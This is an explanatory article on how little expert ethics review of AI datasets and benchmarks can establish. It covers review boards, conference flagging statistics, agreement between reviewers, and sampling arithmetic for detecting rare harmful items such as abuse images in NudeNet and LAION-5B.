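# The limits of expert ethics review for datasets, and how to audit benchmark data

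## What does "reviewed by experts for ethical concerns" mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The items may be exam questions, photographs with a question attached, or social media posts to classify. Training data are the examples a model learns from. The two often come from the same collection. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, has one part for training and another for testing. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, adds a condition for a good benchmark, which is that success on the items should be informative about a real use or a real capability.

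Both kinds of data involve many people. The web is the cheapest source of text and images, and people wrote, photographed or appear in most of what is on it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets, 70 of which took posts from Twitter, now X. Paullada and colleagues describe face datasets that researchers assembled from personal Flickr photos without the knowledge of the people in them. Other people label the items or take the test to provide a human score for comparison with models. A single hateful post can involve its author, its target and an annotator who had to read it.

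Papers that release such datasets often report that experts reviewed the data for ethical concerns. Judging how well a review worked takes three numbers. Prevalence is the share of items that have a given problem. Recall is the share of those items that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that have the problem. Suppose 20 images in a benchmark of 10,000 expose somebody's private life, a prevalence of 0.2%. If a reviewer flags 25 images and 10 of them are among the 20, recall is 50% (10 of 20) and precision is 40% (10 of 25). After the flagged images are removed, half the harmful images are still in the benchmark, which the paper can truthfully describe as reviewed by an expert.

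### Four kinds of review

The phrase may refer to any of four activities, which have little in common beyond the name.

| Review | Who judges | What they see | When | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own reading | The people who built the dataset | Every item, if they choose to look | During construction | They can delete or change anything |
| Subject experts | Specialists whom the authors bring in | All the items or a sample, as the authors decide | Usually before release | They advise the authors |
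| Ethics review board | A committee at the authors' institution | Mainly the research plan and consent forms | Before the research starts | They can approve, demand changes or refuse |
| Conference ethics review | Reviewers whom the conference appoints | The paper, its supplements and a checklist | After submission, mainly if someone flags the paper | They advise the programme committee |

*MANBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly full account of the first kind. The benchmark has 1,314 questions about images. The authors collected the material themselves and screened it for sensitive or inappropriate content. A small pilot group then commented on clarity, relevance and possible offensiveness, but the process did not require approval from anyone outside the project.

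Conferences ask authors to turn this sort of self-assessment into a declaration. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, asks in its checklist whether the research conforms in every respect with its code of ethics. *FIKA-Bench* (2026), an image benchmark, answers yes, "To the best of our assessment", on the grounds that the work uses public data and volunteers' photographs with private details redacted. The wording is candid, but the people making the assessment have an interest in getting the paper published.

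Many papers in language research also carry a free-form ethics statement. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,580 of these statements, extracted from about 8,000 articles from 2022 and 2023 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body. The most common type was a disclaimer, stating for example that the work raises no concerns, that the annotators received fair pay, or that the authors follow the ACL code. Over a third of the papers named no ethical issue. Some of those papers may well have had none, but a reader can't tell from a disclaimer whether anyone looked carefully for problems.

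Review by subject experts is closer to what a lay reader probably imagines. *EthicsMH* (2025) is a pilot benchmark of ethical dilemmas in mental health care. ChatGPT drafted the scenarios, and a mental health professional reviewed every batch and sent faulty scenarios back for regeneration. The professional checked whether the dilemmas were realistic, whether the trade-offs made sense and whether a viewpoint was missing. These checks concern the quality of the test, and expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that anyone also asked whether an item could hurt someone. The same is true of ten hate speech datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, for which outside experts validated part of the annotation. Those experts were checking labels, and only on a subset of the data.

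An ethics review board (in the US, an institutional review board or IRB) is the only one of the four that can stop the work before it starts. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) write in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* that its two main functions are to protect the rights and welfare of human research subjects and to help valuable research go ahead. The practice comes from medicine. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, cite a study of one clinical trial across several centres, in which boards asked for changes to logistics, procedures and consent forms. All of this concerns how researchers will treat participants. A board that approves a plan to collect 50,000 images has not looked at the images, because they haven't been collected yet.

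Conference ethics review happens after the dataset is finished, when it may already be public, and depends on someone flagging the paper. At ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared reviewing service, technical reviewers must justify each flag, and ethics chairs screen it before assigning an in-depth review. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* also warn reviewers against flagging too much, because false alarms burden the process and can delay good research. Ethics reviewers have a narrow task. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* direct them to the paper, the supplementary material and the authors' checklist, and define a "substantial ethical issue" as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. By that standard, a common practice such as scraping photos without asking may not count as an issue.

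NeurIPS gives similar instructions. Its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight areas of risk, including privacy and consent, bias, and research on human subjects, and describe the main job as confirming or rejecting the concern that a technical reviewer raised. Ethics reviewers may also add concerns and suggest remedies. The guidelines don't require them to read items in the dataset. In its call for reviewers for this year's conference, NeurIPS (2026) asks each volunteer to review up to five papers and stresses that only the main programme committee can accept or reject a paper. The committee may reject a paper for gross violations, but rarely does. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, works a little differently. Its programme chairs study flagged papers themselves, may bring in extra reviewers, and use the result in the final decision.

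NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that went to ethics review, and it publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. Readers of a benchmark paper therefore usually can't find out whether an ethics reviewer saw it. If nobody flagged the paper, an ethics reviewer probably never saw it.

### Why review boards seldom examine scraped data

Of the four, a board's approval carries the most weight with outsiders. It is also the easiest for benchmark data to bypass, because of how a board's remit is defined. The rules differ between countries, and the American ones are the best documented.

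Under an older federal definition, which the US National Institutes of Health reproduces in *FAQs from Applicants*, a "human subject" is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction with that person, or identifiable private information. Someone who downloads a million public posts hasn't interacted with anyone, and public posts are arguably not private information. On that reading, the project is not human-subjects research and no board has to review it.

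Even if the information counts as identifiable and private, an exemption may apply. The text that federal agencies share, as printed by the US Social Security Administration (SSA), exempts "secondary research" if the information or specimens "are publicly available". It also exempts secondary research if the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily identify the people it is about, does not contact them and will not re-identify them. The health department, HHS, describes secondary research as reusing information collected for another purpose, and many benchmarks are made this way.

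The exemption has some logic. The information is already out, the researcher doesn't experiment on anyone, and asking a million strangers for consent is impractical. But "public" is a broad category. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers under their own names and, often without realising it, also publish the source files behind them. Scans of those files have found passwords and private keys, all of them public and uploaded by the people concerned.

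What people expect also seems to differ from what the rule assumes. In a survey of Twitter users cited by Pennekamp and colleagues, 61.2% did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought that researchers should not do so without permission. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford have argued that data science is often research about humans even when it falls outside the legal category, and that the field needs review boards and informed consent. But the internet researcher Amy Bruckman has warned that rules that are too strict may push researchers to avoid boards altogether. A study of staff at 59 US boards, also cited by Pennekamp and colleagues, found no consensus on which social computing projects need review, and the staff reported a lack of technical expertise.

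Combining sources makes the problem harder, since two harmless datasets can together identify a person. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County keeps a list of pre-approved holders of public, de-identified data, but in *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* it tells researchers to contact the compliance office if merging several public datasets may raise the risk of identification. Identifiability also changes with technology. Face recognition, for example, can identify people in crowd photos who were previously anonymous. Under the revised federal rule, reproduced in UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, departments must reassess at least every four years which technologies produce identifiable private information.

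### What dataset papers answer

Many datasets come with a datasheet, a document that answers set questions about how the dataset was made and should be used, usually including one about ethical review. In *SELECT*, a benchmark that compares ways of assembling training images, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) answered that question: "There was no ethical review process." On their conference checklist, they marked the question about people's consent as not applicable because the data come from existing datasets. They ran automatic filters for toxic captions and sexual images, and the filters found no toxic images. They thought this unsurprising because the source data had "been previously vetted by machine or human experts". One of those sources was LAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web.

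Zhou and colleagues also answered "No" for MANBench, saying that its data about people come only from existing datasets, which have "already been reviewed and approved by the respective institutions". They name no institution or approval. Their answer also omits images from social media, which they say four of the nine tasks use. Those images may not show any identifiable people, but the datasheet gives no evidence either way.

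A third version appears in *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025), a benchmark that reuses public datasets and simulations. According to its ethics statement, the source datasets underwent "ethical review by their respective publishers". The team that makes a dataset normally publishes it, so this may mean only that each dataset's creators read through their own data.

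Feuer and colleagues' denial is the most useful of the three answers because it is clear. Relying on an earlier approval can be reasonable, but only if the approval exists and covers the new use. For example, agreeing to appear in a study of street photography does not mean agreeing to appear in a test of whether a machine can guess one's mood.

### How often approval is on record

Santy and colleagues counted approvals in the literature on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Fewer than 0.8% of the papers since 2006 had sought board approval, and fewer than 1.3% since 2016. These figures are dated, and they look worse than they are because many NLP papers involve no human subjects. Among 58 papers that the researchers read by hand, 24 had approval for collecting data and 20 for annotation, but only 7 for scraping and 1 for re-purposing existing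 data. MANBench's datasheet refers to someone else's approval for the data it re-purposes.

The hate speech survey is more recent and covers clearly harmful data. Wang and colleagues found 14 papers that stated approval or exemption by a board. Another 27 discussed ethical matters such as anonymisation without disclosing whether any review took place. Newer papers generally did better. Even these 14 statements don't necessarily mean that anyone read the posts, because an exemption can be granted based on a project's category alone. Among 727 studies of Reddit data that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 13.9% mentioned ethics review, mostly to record an exemption, while 28.5% quoted users word for word.

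Ethics reporting is also rare in studies with human participants, where the need for review is clearer than it is for scraped data. In another field, data visualization, Besançon and Isenberg went through 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the IEEE VIS conference and found 189 that reported work with human participants. Of these, 26 reported both ethics approval and informed consent. Only 6 (3.2%) also gave an approval identifier that a reader could check, and 5 of those 6 had authors from a research group that had already faced outside scrutiny over its ethics reporting. The publisher has required a statement on ethics oversight and consent, or an explanation of its absence, since at least January 2023.

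Besançon and Isenberg insist that a paper's failure to mention ethics approval is no evidence that approval was missing, and Wang and colleagues give the same warning. Santy and colleagues, writing earlier, thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone who had gone through a board would fail to mention it. Besançon and Isenberg offer their own papers as counterexamples. Critics had challenged some of these over missing approval details, and investigations cleared them because either no approval procedure had existed at the time or the researchers had followed the procedure without writing it down. The later papers are more convincing on this point because they rest on cases, while Santy and colleagues relied mostly on personal experience.

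A stated approval can also mislead. Besançon had earlier helped investigate a French medical research institute where one approval number appeared in more than 248 papers, which covered different populations and countries. An approval number is useful mainly because it lets outsiders discover this kind of reuse.

Most benchmark papers will never be investigated, and their readers have only the sentence about expert review to go by. None of the dataset papers quoted here reports the recall of its review or estimates how common a harm could be and still be missed. If such a paper reports that experts reviewed the data and found nothing wrong, what can a reader reasonably conclude about the data?

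## Do expert reviewers agree on what is an ethical problem?

One way to test a verdict of "nothing wrong" is to ask a second expert who doesn't know what the first concluded. Agreement doesn't prove the verdict is right, since both experts can miss the same problem. But if experts often disagree, the verdict depends partly on who reviewed the dataset.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful figures, covering both the flagging of papers and the ethics review itself. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Technical reviewers could tick a box to send them a paper, and did so for 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper.

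### Agreement on which papers to flag

That year NeurIPS also tested how consistent its reviewing was overall by giving 882 submissions to two independent committees, which made it possible to compare the committees' ethics flags.

| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
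| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees made the same decision on 843 papers, or 96%, but nearly all of those are papers that neither committee flagged. If the first committee flagged a paper, the chance that the second did too was 3 in 23, about 13%.

Kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Because both committees flagged so few papers, they would have agreed on 95.03% of them by chance. They actually agreed on 95.58%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is 0.55 / 4.97, or about 0.11. If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had about half a flagged paper in common on average, instead of three, so they were responding to something in the papers, but only weakly.

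Reviewers within the same committee also rarely agreed. Of the flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer, and only 8 papers in the whole conference had flags from more than one.

The same table allows a rough estimate of how many papers both committees missed, using a method from ecology called capture-recapture. Suppose someone catches 23 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 22 fish includes 3 with marks. If marked fish are as common in the lake as in the second catch, the lake holds about 23 × 22 / 3, or 169 fish. A common correction for small samples lowers this to (24 × 23 / 4) − 1, or 137. With the two committees' flags in place of the two catches, an estimated 137 to 169 of the 882 papers (16% to 19%) would be flagged by some committee, compared with the 42 that these two found together.

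This estimate assumes that the collection stayed the same between reviews, which it did. It also assumes that the committees worked independently and that every paper was equally easy to catch. The last assumption surely fails, because reviewers notice a paper on face surveillance more readily than one with a consent problem in an appendix. When both committees catch the obvious cases, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low.

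False flags, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Some reviewers flagged papers because they thought the results were poorly presented. Another committee is unlikely to repeat such a flag, so it raises one committee's count without raising the overlap. Ethics reviewers later agreed that there was no issue in about 35% of the flagged papers that two of them had read. If 35% of each committee's flags were false, and all three shared flags were sound, the estimate drops to about 60 or 70 papers, and each committee would have found between a fifth and a quarter of them. The estimate is also uncertain because the overlap is only three papers. With two shared papers the simple formula would have given 253, and with five, 101. The estimate is good enough to show that the committees missed more than they found, but not how much more.

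The organisers searched for keywords late in the process and found some missed papers, including papers on surveillance, papers on generating faces or voices, and papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes similar searches the following year, which again found papers with clear problems that nobody had flagged. In 2021 the organisers had also initially left the new Datasets and Benchmarks track out of ethics review. Once they included it, reviewers flagged 10 papers, and the conference rejected one partly on ethical grounds.

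### Agreement once a paper has a flag

The ethics reviewers agreed much more often. Of the flagged papers, 202 received two ethics reviews. Both reviewers saw an ethical issue in 39% of these papers, and both ticked the box for "no ethical issue" in 35%. They disagreed on the other 26% or so.

The two reviewers agreed on 74% of papers. If they are treated as interchangeable, the agreement expected by chance is about 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. When one reviewer saw an issue, the other also saw one about 75% of the time, compared with 13% for flags. When one saw no issue, the other saw one about a quarter of the time.

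So selecting papers for ethics review was much less reliable than judging the papers already selected. This is plausibly because the organisers had chosen the ethics reviewers for their expertise and usually told them what kind of concern had come up, whereas a technical reviewer had only a checkbox on a form mostly about other things.

Part of the gap is arithmetic, though, because agreement is harder when problems are rare. Two judges who each find 80% of the problem papers and wrongly flag 5% of the others would have a kappa of 0.58 if half of all papers had a problem, but only 0.18 if 2% did. The NeurIPS figures therefore don't prove that technical reviewers have worse ethical judgement. But whatever the cause, benchmark papers go through the less reliable stage of review first.

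Ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether authors had acknowledged a problem. For 82% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had. This gives a kappa of about 0.23, if every reviewer gave one answer or the other. The form may have confused reviewers, since the percentages imply that for at least 17% of papers, both found no ethical issue but at least one also reported that the authors had not acknowledged the issue.

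Some of these disagreements were about what authors are responsible for. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read all 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which covered 50 papers. One ethics reviewer thought that two questionable image datasets were established enough that a single team shouldn't have to answer for using them. Another told authors to remove the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset from their experiments. The authors agreed, and said they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Still, almost 90% of the ethics reviews addressed at least one concern that technical reviewers had flagged, although that count includes papers flagged without a stated reason. Most ethics reviews of rejected papers are not public, so the harder cases may be missing from this sample.

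### Reports since 2021

The most relevant figures for benchmarks come from the 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks track, where technical reviewers flagged 81 papers and ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of them (38%). Luccioni and colleagues classed 2 of the 31 as minor, 25 as serious and 4 as severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The concerns included consent, privacy and web scraping. Finding the 29 serious or severe cases seems to justify the 50 reviews that confirmed no problem. The same track accepted the paper on LAION-5B that year.

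In the main track, reviewers flagged 419 papers, and at least 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue. More than 112 of the flags came with no explanation, so the ethics reviewers had to guess the concern.

A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of flagged papers in the dataset track had fallen from 25.06% to 10.96%. The organisers were "heartened" and thought researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Their comparison used a 2022 total of 112 flagged papers for the track, whereas Luccioni and colleagues had reported 81. Even with the lower number, the rate fell from about 18%. But flags are such an unreliable measure that the drop could equally mean reviewers had become more reluctant to raise them. The number of flagged papers in the track hardly changed (112, then 107), while submissions more than doubled.

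Across the whole conference, the share of papers that reviewers flagged then rose from 3.77% in 2023 to 5.48% (958 papers) in 2024, according to NeurIPS (2024). This rise and the earlier fall are probably weak evidence about the ethics of the papers, because if the fall showed that researchers had become more careful, the rise would show that they had become careless again.

At natural language processing conferences, ethics chairs also screen the flags. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that chairs fill in for their successors, shows how much this screening varies.

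| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given an ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 14% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 20% |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 59% |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 50% |

At ACL 2024, the chairs thought that 75 papers needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Of the 56 that got one, 1 had no issue, 24 had minor issues and 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting the other 4. This false-alarm rate is much lower than at NeurIPS, which suggests that screening by chairs works, at least for the papers they send to review. At ACL 2025, the chairs sent a larger share to review, and of the 154 papers reviewed, 24 had no real issue and another 68 had only minor ones.

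The flags may also have improved. In February 2024, ACL Rolling Review complained that a "huge majority" of flagged papers came without a usable justification, and that many flags were about a missing ethics section, which isn't mandatory. It also told reviewers not to send a paper to full ethics review merely for inadequate consent or a possible copyright violation. They had already identified the problem, so they should raise it in their ordinary review. This saves time, but a count of ethics reviews therefore leaves out some well-founded concerns about data. At ACL 2024, one reviewer and one chair reached each decision together, so the results can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

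In 2023, the programme chairs of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, went through 190 flagged papers. At least 20 received a detailed ethics review, and five needed changes before final acceptance. The conference gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, which makes sense if the aim is to check what gets published. The chairs also discussed concerns about unflagged papers in their final meetings, because technical reviewers could not be relied on to flag everything.

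More recent accounts provide less evidence on this question. ICLR (2026) describes a process with 76,139 reviews and discusses AI-written reviews and invented references at length, but gives no ethics-review counts. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives none either. However, a NeurIPS survey of the track's reviewers helps explain why flags are unreliable. Of the 155 respondents, 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone, without inspecting it directly. The true share may be higher, since conscientious reviewers are probably more likely to respond.

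### Why reviewers differ

Expertise is part of the explanation. Of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, 92 knew about discrimination and fairness, but only 13 knew about legal compliance. Technical reviewers flagged nearly as many papers for legal concerns (28) as for fairness (34). A reviewer who has worked on bias may not notice a problem in a dataset's licence terms. The short schedule also matters, because ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper to judge it, even though the conference did not require them to.

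Conference reviewers judge papers, while a benchmark audit also has to judge individual items. Two studies in which people with different backgrounds labeled the same items show how much a verdict can depend on who gives it. Neither study involved ethics reviewers, and both were about harmful content, not consent or privacy.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. They recruited 123 Americans from several age and ethnic groups to rate them, and discarded the work of 19 who seemed careless, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. A trust and safety professional also labelled every conversation, and a panel of five experts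 verified the labels.

The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert saw a danger that the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts were in-house staff who write guidelines for raters, which may explain some of the difference. The rules covered behavior such as promoting a brand, which a member of the public might not consider unsafe even when asked directly.

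The majority vote also hides disagreement among raters. Of all individual ratings, 33% were "unsafe". If 45 of the 104 raters thought a conversation was unsafe, the majority vote would still be "safe", and an expert who called it unsafe would disagree with the majority but agree with 45 raters. Agreement within ethnic groups also varied by group and by measure. Latine raters agreed with each other the most by one measure, and White raters did by two others.

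Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) found larger differences in *MetaHarm*. They collected YouTube videos that seemed likely to be harmful and had three kinds of labellers judge 19,422 of them. The "experts" were ten students of communication and digital media who had trained on a detailed list of harms. The others were paid online workers and GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now long out of date.

| Labeller | Share of videos called harmful | Agreement within the group |
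|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 77.8% | 88% raw agreement |
| Online workers | 65.2% | 0.21 (alpha) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 0.78 (alpha, repeated runs) |

Alpha is similar to kappa and has the same scale. The students' 88% is a raw percentage, which overstates their agreement because they called most videos harmful. If the videos used for this check had the same mix as the rest, 88% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. On hate and harassment, the category closest to what an ethics reviewer might worry about, their raw agreement was only 59%.

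All three kinds of labeller called the same video harmful in 26.3% of cases and harmless in 3.0%. If each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "harmful" for about 27% of videos and "harmless" for about 1.5%. Unanimous "harmful" labels were therefore about as common as expected by chance, though the comparison is approximate because some videos lacked a label, either because they had gone offline or because no majority emerged.

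High agreement within a group doesn't show that the group is right. Training can make experts more consistent simply by giving them the same rules, including questionable ones. The students' list, for example, counted online gaming videos as potentially addictive and exaggerated titles as harmful in themselves. Two students who have learned this list will probably agree that a gaming video is harmful, and someone who finds the list silly will disagree with both. GPT-4-Turbo also agreed with itself quite well, but it found the least harm.

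### Errors and differences in values

The organisers of these conferences could reply that they never meant ethics review to be a reliable filter. Bengio and colleagues called it "educational, not prohibitive", and assigned ethics reviewers even to papers likely to be rejected on technical grounds, so that the authors would get feedback. In its call for this year's reviewers, NeurIPS still describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Even when it rejected papers on ethical grounds, NeurIPS gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

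If ethics review aims to educate authors, two conflicting reviews can be more useful than one, and there is some evidence that authors listen. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews that Liu and colleagues read, and every reply that could be assessed for openness to the suggestions showed some. The response rate across all 452 ethics reviews that year was lower, at 31%. The advice was also fairly gentle. Adding a paragraph about privacy may well teach authors something, but it doesn't remove photographs from a dataset. Two thirds of the public reviews asked for additions to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation, and 6% asked for something to be removed.

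The reply is fair to the organisers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a benchmark is safe to use. A process meant to start a discussion can succeed even when it misses most of the problems, but then the fact that a paper went through it is weak evidence about the data. Unreliable flagging also hurts the educational aim, because authors whose papers aren't flagged get no ethics feedback.

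Some disagreement between reviewers is arguably legitimate. Luccioni and colleagues report debates over whether researchers may download data from public repositories to train models, and note that laws and ethical standards differ between countries. They didn't require approval from an ethics review board, partly because boards are much harder to reach in some countries than in others. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about a dataset and still disagree about whether it should exist. Aroyo and colleagues make a similar case about safety ratings. They avoid calling differences between raters "bias" and argue that reducing everyone's answers to one correct label throws away information about who objects to what.

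Reviewers do hold different views of ethics, but that can't explain most of what went wrong with the flags in 2021. Technical reviewers missed papers that used withdrawn datasets, even though whether a paper uses one is a question of fact. Reviewers who flagged papers for badly presented results weren't expressing a different view of ethics. Plagiarism was among the flags because the organisers had mistakenly listed it on the form. In MetaHarm, the online workers took a median of 18 minutes to judge 25 videos, or about 44 seconds each, so their low agreement may be due more to rushing than to firmly held views.

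The cause of other disagreements is harder to find. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness, badly designed questions and unclear items, even with 104 raters per conversation and a record of how long each one took. A conference with two ethics reviewers per paper has far less evidence. One practical test is to show the reviewers the same evidence and ask them again. If one of them had overlooked the licence or misunderstood the form, the disagreement should disappear. If it persists, it is more likely to be about values, and a third reviewer's vote won't settle it. The paper could then report the objection and how many reviewers shared it, so that people deciding whether to use the benchmark can judge for themselves.

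## How rare a harm can a human reviewer detect?

Most items in a large dataset go unread, so a finding of "no problems" is based on a sample. The size of that sample limits how rare a harm reviewers can detect, even if they never make a mistake.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of the items in a dataset have some problem, and a reviewer reads n items picked at random. Each item is free of the problem with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of items have the problem, a sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time. A sample of 1,000 will include none about once in 23,000 tries, according to *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts from samples.

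The 95% upper limit on the prevalence p is the value at which a random sample of n items would have a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher prevalence, a clean sample would be less likely. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. A reviewer who reads 300 random items and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 1%. *SignalCount* uses 90% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 2.3.

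The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item in the sample. If the reviewer's recall is r, the probability of flagging a given item is rp instead of p (ignoring false alarms), and the limit becomes 3/(rn). Reading 500 items with 60% recall gives the same limit as reading 300 with perfect recall.

A clean sample, one in which no harm is found, is also weak evidence for one low rate over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works this out for safety tests of AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for datasets. If a test of 520 prompts is clean and the true rate of harm is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 43%. The test would need about 6,000 prompts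 for a clean result to be 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Even at the lower rate, though, a test that long would find no harm only 5% of the time.

### Three worked cases

If experts read 500 random items from a benchmark of 10,000 and flag none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, so up to about 60 items could be bad. If the experts' recall is 60%, the limit rises to 1%, or about 100 items. The exact figures are slightly lower (58 and 98) because the rule of three ignores the fact that the experts never draw the same item twice.

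Two real image collections had lower rates of harmful images. NudeNet has more than 700,000 images, and researchers use it to build detectors of sexually explicit content. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports that NudeNet contains nearly 680 known or suspected child sexual abuse images, including more than 120 of identified victims. LAION-5B has more than 5.85 billion entries, according to LAION (2023), the non-profit that released it. Stanford researchers, with help from the Canadian centre, confirmed 1,008 abuse images there.

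| Harmful images | Share of dataset | Random images needed for a 95% chance of including one | Needed for a 95% chance of flagging one at 60% recall | Time to view the smaller sample at 5 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, all (about 680) | 0.097% | 3,100 | 5,100 | 4 hours |
| NudeNet, identified victims (about 120) | 0.017% | 17,500 | 29,000 | 24 hours |
| LAION-5B, confirmed (1,008) | 0.000017% | 17 million | 29 million | 24,000 hours |

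A sample of 500 NudeNet images has about a 62% chance of containing none of the 680. For LAION-5B, reviewing a sample of 17 million images would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. The confirmed images are an undercount, so the real task is somewhat easier, and 2,400 hours would be enough if the true number were ten times higher. But this work would only reveal that a problem exists. On average, the sample of 17 million would contain about three of the 1,008 confirmed images, leaving the other 1,005 in the dataset.

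Most benchmarks are much smaller, and people can read them whole. At five seconds each, 10,000 items take 14 hours. A full reading has no sampling error, so the only limit is the reviewer's recall. Suppose a reviewer with 60% recall reads everything and flags nothing. If the benchmark has three bad items, the chance of missing all of them is 0.4³, or about 6%. With four, it is under 3%. About three bad items at most could therefore remain after a full reading that flags nothing, compared with about 100 after the sample of 500.

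As a compromise, reviewers can read half of a dataset. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 8,598 sessions, each a series of linked questions. Six PhD students inspected half of the content and found problems in 0.4% of it, and the team then screened the other half for the patterns the students had seen. This was a check on quality, such as format and whether a question has one clear answer, but an ethics audit could use the same design. The design could miss a kind of problem that the students didn't find in the first half, because nobody would screen the second half for it. If the half was random and the students missed nothing, about four sessions with such a problem could remain. If they caught only 60% of such problems, there could be about eight in the whole benchmark. That is still a strong result, but it required reading about 26,000 questions and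 answers, or 4,400 per student.

These figures for whole and half readings rest on two doubtful assumptions: that reviewers miss items at random, and that recall stays at 60% even when there are only a handful of bad items.

### People miss more when there is less to find

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in either half or 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage scans and signs of disease in medical images.

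Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, because no patient's treatment depended on the results.

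The effect gets worse for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a phone game in which players search baggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff suggests that people adjust to how often each type of target appears. If so, a reviewer who regularly finds swear words in a dataset may still overlook its only medical record. And if recall fell to 27%, a reviewer would need to check about 11,400 random NudeNet images, instead of 3,100, for a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 680.

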